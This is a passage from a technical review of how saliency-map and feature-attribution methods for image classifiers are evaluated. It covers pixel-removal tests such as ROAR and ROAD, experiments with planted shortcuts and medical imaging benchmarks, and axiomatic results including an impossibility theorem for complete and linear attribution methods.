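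Rong and colleagues describe the problem in terms of mutual information, $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, as it usually can when they all have the same color.

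To see how much a mask reveals about the class, the group trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, without the images' colors. The images came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. This casts doubt on ROAR's most striking result. Unlike a random mask, which contains no information about the class, a mask that follows the object may contain a great deal. A method can therefore score worse than random choice even if it found important pixels, because its masks reveal the label.

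To solve this, they fill the gaps less conspicuously. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbors has a weight of $1/6$, and each diagonal one has a weight of $1/12$. If the direct neighbors all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$ before noise. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together.

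The new filling changed the rankings. With a constant color, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked best in both cases. Across all eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from about 0 to 0.61.

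Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the gaps were less visible. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It takes about 1% of ROAR's computing time and tests the network that the map is meant to explain.

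### How reliable are the scores?

Consistent rankings can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favor blurry maps. An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests the same about ROAR. The developers of the method introduced in that paper suspected that Grad-CAM had beaten it only because Grad-CAM's maps were smoother. When they smoothed their own maps, their method matched Grad-CAM. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the gain came from a change in the maps' appearance.

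In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues used methods from psychological testing to check pixel-removal scores. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, using one small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average color, but SHAP scored best if they used random colors. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the ranking roughly reversed, and the edge detector scored best.

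An edge detector can do well when the test removes the least relevant pixels first, because it gives flat areas of color a low score, and replacing a flat area with the average color destroys little. Removing the most relevant pixels first has the opposite problem, because an edge loses some contrast but stays visible when every pixel along it takes on the average color.

A user usually wants to know about one map, such as the one for a particular patient's scan. Tomsett and colleagues therefore asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. They measured this with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector. So a method that scores best on average may give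 a worse map than its rivals for a particular image.

Different scores also disagreed about the same maps. One score, "faithfulness", alters one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the output with each pixel's attribution, so the problem with redundant features described above can affect it. Its correlation with the AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The group stresses that these results come from a single model and show only that such scores can be unreliable.

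Later work has looked for ways to judge the scores. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the "diagnosticity" of a score $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the score ranks $u$ higher. This is the right quantity to measure, but estimating it requires pairs of explanations for which a researcher already knows which is more faithful.

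*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that the results of pixel-removal tests depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice matters when the network is wrong, because a map that explains the mistake may not highlight the evidence for the correct class.

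*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD to compare a new method with others on three ImageNet classifiers. The new method had the best combined score on all three, and the results varied very little across three random seeds. But the seeds changed only the noise in the filling and the order of removal, so this stability doesn't rule out a bias toward blurry maps. The developers also measured how well the maps located objects, in line with Tomsett and colleagues' advice not to rely on a single score.

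### What a good score supports

A good deletion or ROAD score means only that, on the images tested and with the chosen filling, removing the pixels that one method ranks highest lowers this network's output faster than removing those that another method ranks highest. The comparison is more convincing if the method also beats random choice and an edge detector, and if the result holds for several fillings and both removal orders. A good ROAR score supports a conclusion about the data, namely that the highlighted pixels contain information about the label that a new network cannot easily find elsewhere.

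A good score on a pixel-removal test does not show that a map explains why the network chose one class over another. LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$, for example, scored well in tests by Samek and colleagues, although its maps depend very little on the class.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

People who use explanation methods rarely have a reliable score for choosing between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the five to ten most important features and cared about which features these were, their order and their signs. Almost all thought that importance scores were not comparable between methods.

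Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both. If one explanation ranks the top three features as age, prior offenses and sex, and another ranks them as prior offenses, age and sex, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is $1/3$.

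The group tested six methods on tables, text and images. Their first dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and they mostly compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average about 0.71. A high value on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of agreement. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

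For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features they scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), which score whole regions of an image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is expected. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, the first pair gives local attributions and the second gives global ones, so both pairs may be right.

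Practitioners did not resolve the disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked the examples to cover different levels of agreement, so this is not an estimate of how often explanations disagree in practice. Participants often differed on which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

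*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This changes the model rather than showing which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement is also poor evidence of faithfulness when the methods share a weakness. For example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by the image.

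## Can saliency maps find faults planted in a model?

Pixel-removal scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary network looks like. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature in the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, and making sure that the network relies on it. A correct map must then highlight the watermark. Yona and Greenfeld's constructed tasks used the same approach on a small scale. Larger experiments suggest that maps can confirm a visible fault that the user already suspects, but are much less reliable for finding an unsuspected one.

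### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Suppose someone adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer. A network could learn to use the watermark, the tumor or both, and it might be equally accurate in all three cases. A saliency map that doesn't highlight the watermark could therefore still be correct.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by making the original features less useful. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted feature can then have an expected accuracy of at most

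$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

They add the watermark afterward, to match the new labels. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are as random as coin tosses, so only the watermark predicts them. If a network classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly, it must be using the watermark, because the probability of guessing that well is about $10^{-44}$.

The network may also rely on the watermark's absence. If only positive images have one, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class, and a correct map of a negative image may highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the alterations could have changed. Their score is the share of the total attribution that falls on this region $F$,

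$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$.

Other researchers train the network first and then check what it uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the second network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The first network relies far more on the object, so its saliency map should give the object more importance than the second network's map of the same picture does.

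### How much attribution falls on the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images of similar bird species with randomly assigned labels, and planted watermarks, blur, noise, or changes in brightness or hue in the images. About 70 networks reached more than 95% accuracy. Because the labels were random, these networks must have relied on the alterations, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. None of the five saliency methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. This is about halfway between the 40% expected from a random map and the result expected from a correct one.

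The methods detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the maps during training. As a network became more accurate, it had to rely more on the planted feature. However, the feature's share of the attribution rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations of method and feature, the trend was weak or noisy.

They then let the original features predict some of the labels by raising $r$. To work out how much credit the planted features $M$ should still get, they used Shapley values. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy with only the listed features available, and let $O$ stand for the original features. The planted features' credit is

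$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big].$$

For a perfect classifier, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are both 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. The total credit is 0.5, so the planted features should receive a share of at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, for example, this is 70%. SHAP approximates Shapley values, but its attribution decreased with $r$ in this way only for watermarks. This is limited evidence against SHAP, because the formula divides up the accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides up the output for a single image.

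Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They altered beer reviews so that only the choice between the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label, and trained a network that reached more than 97% accuracy. Such a network has attention weights, which determine how strongly each word contributes to its summary of the sentence, and some researchers treat these weights as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

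Yang and Kim looked for the opposite error, attribution to something unimportant. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM distinguished best between the object network and the scene network, while Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. In another test, they compared the scene network's maps with and without the pasted object. The object should receive less attribution than the scenery it covers, since it is less useful for naming the scene. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient produced this result most often.

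In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the network's logits almost unchanged. Most methods other than the gradient and Grad-CAM still gave the region much more attribution once the dog was there, in over 80% of the images. But this test may be too strict. Although the dog has almost no total effect, some of its pixels may raise a logit while others lower it by about the same amount, and a correct map could show both. Yang and Kim displayed only positive attributions, which would make such a dog look important.

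### Which faults can a developer see?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault that a developer might have to find.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the training data | All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | The background stood out |
| Wrong training labels | 10% of the labels flipped | Little difference between correctly and wrongly labeled images |
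| Damaged weights | Layers of VGG-16 reset from the top down | No response to the upper layers from several methods that alter the backward pass |
| Unfamiliar test images | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other images | Maps that often looked normal |

The maps were most clearly successful at finding the shortcut. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly even when they contained no animal. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal mask that gave all the credit to the background. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. With a second mask, weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second comparison is more lenient, since it mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way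 with and without an animal.

Zhou and colleagues dispute that the first mask was correct. A network they trained on the same data was accurate when given only the background, only the animal, or both. The 97% therefore shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animals, so a correct map might highlight both. The experiment is still evidence that maps can reveal a conspicuous background, but its scores don't show how accurately the maps do so.

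For the wrong labels, the group compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The maps may still be faithful, because a network can extract the same features from a dog whichever label it learns. But they won't help a developer find the mislabeled images.

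The damaged weights repeat the model randomization test, with similar results.

A normal-looking map can be misleading when the network was not trained on the kind of image it is given. Maps of clothing from a network trained on clothing resembled those from networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet photographs. For the gradient, the SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, but the rank correlation was practically zero. The maps looked alike because they all showed the outline of the clothing, but they ranked the pixels quite differently.

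Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the normal model, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For models trained on wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1 in the same order, but most participants said their reason was the wrong predictions rather than the maps. Participants also rejected the model with a reset top layer and the model with unfamiliar breeds mainly because of the predictions.

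The model with the shortcut was a better test of the maps, because a network that relies on the background can still name the right breed. The maps revealed the shortcut, and most participants noticed that the highlighting was not what they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people recommended the model. All the participants saw maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps contributed beyond the predictions. The researchers also caution that people may rely less on predictions when the subject is less familiar than dogs.

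### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

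To verify that a network uses the planted feature $c$ as a sign of class $j$, they take images that it assigns to other classes, add the feature and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with } c = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\big).$$

They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and planted feature. This test is more convincing than accuracy on the planted feature alone because it shows that the feature overrides whatever else is in the image.

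They then compared the saliency maps of tagged images to a mask that gave all the credit to the tag. The table gives the SSIM for faulty networks, then for normal networks, which ignore the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
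| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second number in each pair is often nearly as high as the first, and for the gradient on dogs it is higher, so a tag that stands out in a map is weak evidence that the network uses it. The researchers conclude that the methods find the tag, as the first numbers suggest when taken alone. SSIM may exaggerate the similarity, since its score also rises when two maps are dark in the same places. Of the methods, Guided Backpropagation matched the mask best when the network used the tag, and in most cases also when it didn't, as expected of a method that traces edges. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

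An unknown shortcut is harder to find, partly because the images an engineer inspects may not contain it. If an X-ray has no tag, even a network that relies heavily on tags has to base its decision on something else, such as the bones. A faithful map will highlight the bones and look normal. An engineer who suspects the tag can choose X-rays that have one, request maps for the class it indicates, and check whether the maps highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, the engineer has to come across such X-rays and then recognize the highlighted area as a problem.

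Adebayo and colleagues measured this difficulty by comparing the maps that faulty and normal networks produced for images without the tag. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The numbers alone don't establish this, because on their scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity. But maps from separately trained networks often differ even without a fault. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained two networks of the same design to detect collapsed lungs, and found an average SSIM between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the method. So the engineer could not tell whether a difference came from the tag, and usually has no normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence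 Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, and influence functions, which list the training images that mattered most to a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

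| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants were less enthusiastic about the faulty model when they saw SmoothGrad maps than when they saw only its predictions, but they were still undecided. Telling them about possible shortcuts did not change the median response. Only participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw TCAV results rejected the model. TCAV has an advantage here because it tests a named concept directly, but someone first has to think of the concept.

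### The copyright tag in the horse pictures

Saliency maps have nevertheless exposed shortcuts that nobody had suspected. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two image classifiers with excellent accuracy on Pascal VOC. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes local image features statistically. For some pictures of horses, the neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag.

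About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that neither the organizers nor the participants of the Pascal VOC competition noticed them for many years. The title of the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the questioners' facial expressions.

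Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the maps by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The maps had therefore correctly distinguished the classifier that used the tag from the one that did not. This is strong evidence for LRP in this case, although the faulty classifier was not a neural network. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later reported the same shortcut in a neural network, where 95% of the sampled maps gave the tag a large contribution to "horse".

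The discovery is consistent with the 2022 study. The tag was visible, sat in one place and appeared in many of the pictures people inspected. If a fifth of the images contain a tag, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. If only one image in a hundred contains it, that chance is 82%, so even perfectly faithful maps of the sample would usually not reveal the tag.

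Inspecting more maps helps, but people can miss patterns in them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a program that computes LRP maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, it separated the maps that highlighted a tag from those that highlighted a horse and rider or the hurdles of a riding course. It also revealed a fault in the neural network, which recognized some airplanes by the uniform blue padding added to make the pictures square. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They confirmed the fault by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

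### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often compare saliency maps with areas that radiologists have marked. This comparison measures localization, which is whether a map highlights the abnormality. It tests faithfulness only if the network uses the abnormality. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network need not highlight the fracture, so it could score poorly on localization even though it correctly reveals a fault.

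Localization scores also depend on how much of the abnormality a network uses. A radiologist outlines the whole lesion, but a classifier may use only part of its edge. A faithful map would then leave most of the outlined area dark.

Arun and colleagues compared maps from eight saliency methods with markings of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured the overlap by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The area summarizes both across all cutoffs for counting a pixel as highlighted.

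| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average marking is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the network. For pneumonia, it beat every saliency method except XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. A method can therefore get a respectable localization score just by marking where pneumonia usually appears.

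XRAI located the abnormalities best, but it failed the model randomization test on both datasets. Its maps from a fully random network resembled those from the trained network more than maps of different patients resembled each other. SmoothGrad, alone or combined with Integrated Gradients, produced maps that matched the pneumonia markings better when the network was random than when it was trained.

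In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven did worse than the radiologists at locating ten common conditions. According to the paper's abstract, Grad-CAM trailed the radiologists most on small abnormalities with complex shapes, and it located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. Its difficulty with small shapes is unsurprising, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid.

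Results on other scans vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to its core. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the highest-scoring point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the tumor in 91% of 912 CT images. The overlap between the highlighted and marked areas, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.72. These maps could guide a radiologist to most of the tumors, but high overlap alone does not prove that the network relied on the tumors.

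A hospital that mainly wants to locate abnormalities can avoid the problem by training a network to do that, as Arun and colleagues recommend. It could also use a classifier with a built-in map. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that, like the restricted transformer of Jeanneret and colleagues, judges patches of the image separately. The classifier's average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates sick from healthy patients, was 0.907 for ten conditions, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. A built-in map could still highlight a hospital tag, but only if the tag contributed to the diagnosis.

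## Do mathematical guarantees make an attribution correct?

An experiment with a planted fault tests a method on a few networks, whereas a proof can cover every network. Some saliency methods have been proved to satisfy axioms, which are properties that their developers say any attribution should have. Integrated Gradients and the methods based on Shapley values owe much of their reputation to these proofs. The proofs are sound, but the axioms have little to do with what users usually want to know, such as whether the prediction would change if a watermark were missing.

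### The argument from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could distinguish errors in the map from odd behavior by the network or side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms, which are requirements that a method should meet on any network.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution |
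| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable and have equal values get equal attributions |

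The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom wherever the function is flat. LRP and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance, but this is a flaw only if an explanation should describe a network's outputs rather than its internal process.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms. A theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants shows that any method with the dummy, invariance, linearity and completeness properties must add up gradients along paths from the baseline to the input. If the method uses only one path and must also satisfy symmetry, that path has to be the straight line, which is the path Integrated Gradients uses.

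This uniqueness disappears if a method may average over several paths, because Shapley values satisfy the same axioms but can give a different answer. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the point. Shapley values give each feature half, because the output rises only once both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. Other researchers have since found further sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

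### The same attribution for opposite behavior

The axioms govern how a method divides up the output, but users often want to know what the network would do if the input were different. Two functions of a single feature, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$, illustrate the difference when the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| $x$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
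| $g(x)$ | 0 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.77 |

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A reader who took the positive attribution to mean that increasing $x$ raises the score would be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$.

An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. The function $4x - 4x^2$ equals 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so its attribution is 0, although its slope at $x = 1$ is $-4$. Yet practitioners typically discard features whose SHAP values are small on average, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example in which Liu and colleagues concluded that clinical trial eligibility rules with Shapley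 values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. This is correct, but that meaning applies to the whole change from the baseline to the input, so it doesn't show what a small change to the input would do.

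### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They imagine a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about the network's behavior near the input, for example that the output rises or falls with feature $x_j$. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any method that is complete and linear,

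$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for both values, and a user who always rejects the first hypothesis gets 0 and 1. In both cases, the values add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a sum above 1, not that half of all readings of real networks are wrong.

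The theorem needs only a weak form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
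- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

A model that uses only one feature illustrates the idea behind the proof. By completeness, the feature's attribution equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, and the baseline output can be anything, whatever the model does near the input. For example, if $f$ falls in a straight line from 6 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 0.9 at $x = 0.9$, and $f(x) = x$ from there to 1.1, the attribution at $x = 1$ is $1 - 6 = -5$, even though $f$ is rising there. Choosing a different baseline output can give any other attribution. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, since the model can ignore all but one.

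Such functions may look contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages over simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. They report that at $x = 1$ the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope in 25% to 50% of cases. The error rate depends on the baseline more than their statement of the result suggests. They require only that the average of $X^n$ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. For $n = 2$, a baseline distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6 gives the wrong sign whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30% of the time. A single baseline point at 0.8 also meets their condition, but the sign is then wrong only about 2% of the time, because the attribution reflects the local slope more closely when the baseline is closer to the input.

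### How the methods did on trained networks

The group then tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and picked 20 test examples. To see how a network behaved, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network again. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

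SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The image results are limited evidence against heatmaps because the researchers tested a sample of ten individual pixels per image. A person looking at a heatmap wants to know about a region, and a map could misjudge single pixels but still find the right region. The theorem does not have this limitation, because Bilodeau and colleagues also extend it to groups of features.

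### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not apply to two simple procedures. The first is to use the gradient, which reliably predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even then. The second, for larger changes, is to alter the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with enough runs, the user can determine whether the output depends on a feature, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

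Treating the watermark as a single feature and editing it out takes much less work. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the tag in the horse pictures, but the user first has to suspect that the watermark affects the network's decision.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Even in a linear model, changing the baseline can reverse how Integrated Gradients ranks the features, with both results satisfying every axiom. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, the attributions are $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with a baseline of $(1, 0)$. In the second case, $x_1$ gets zero because it already has its baseline value.

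Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero. For photographs, they suggest a black image but acknowledge that random noise would also do. They add that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges, which makes a map more plausible but not more faithful.

The baseline can also change without anyone noticing. In MNIST, pixel values usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The new network had the same weights and made the same prediction for every digit. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. Gradient times input, for example,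 ignored the black background in the first version and the white strokes in the second, because those pixels had the value zero.

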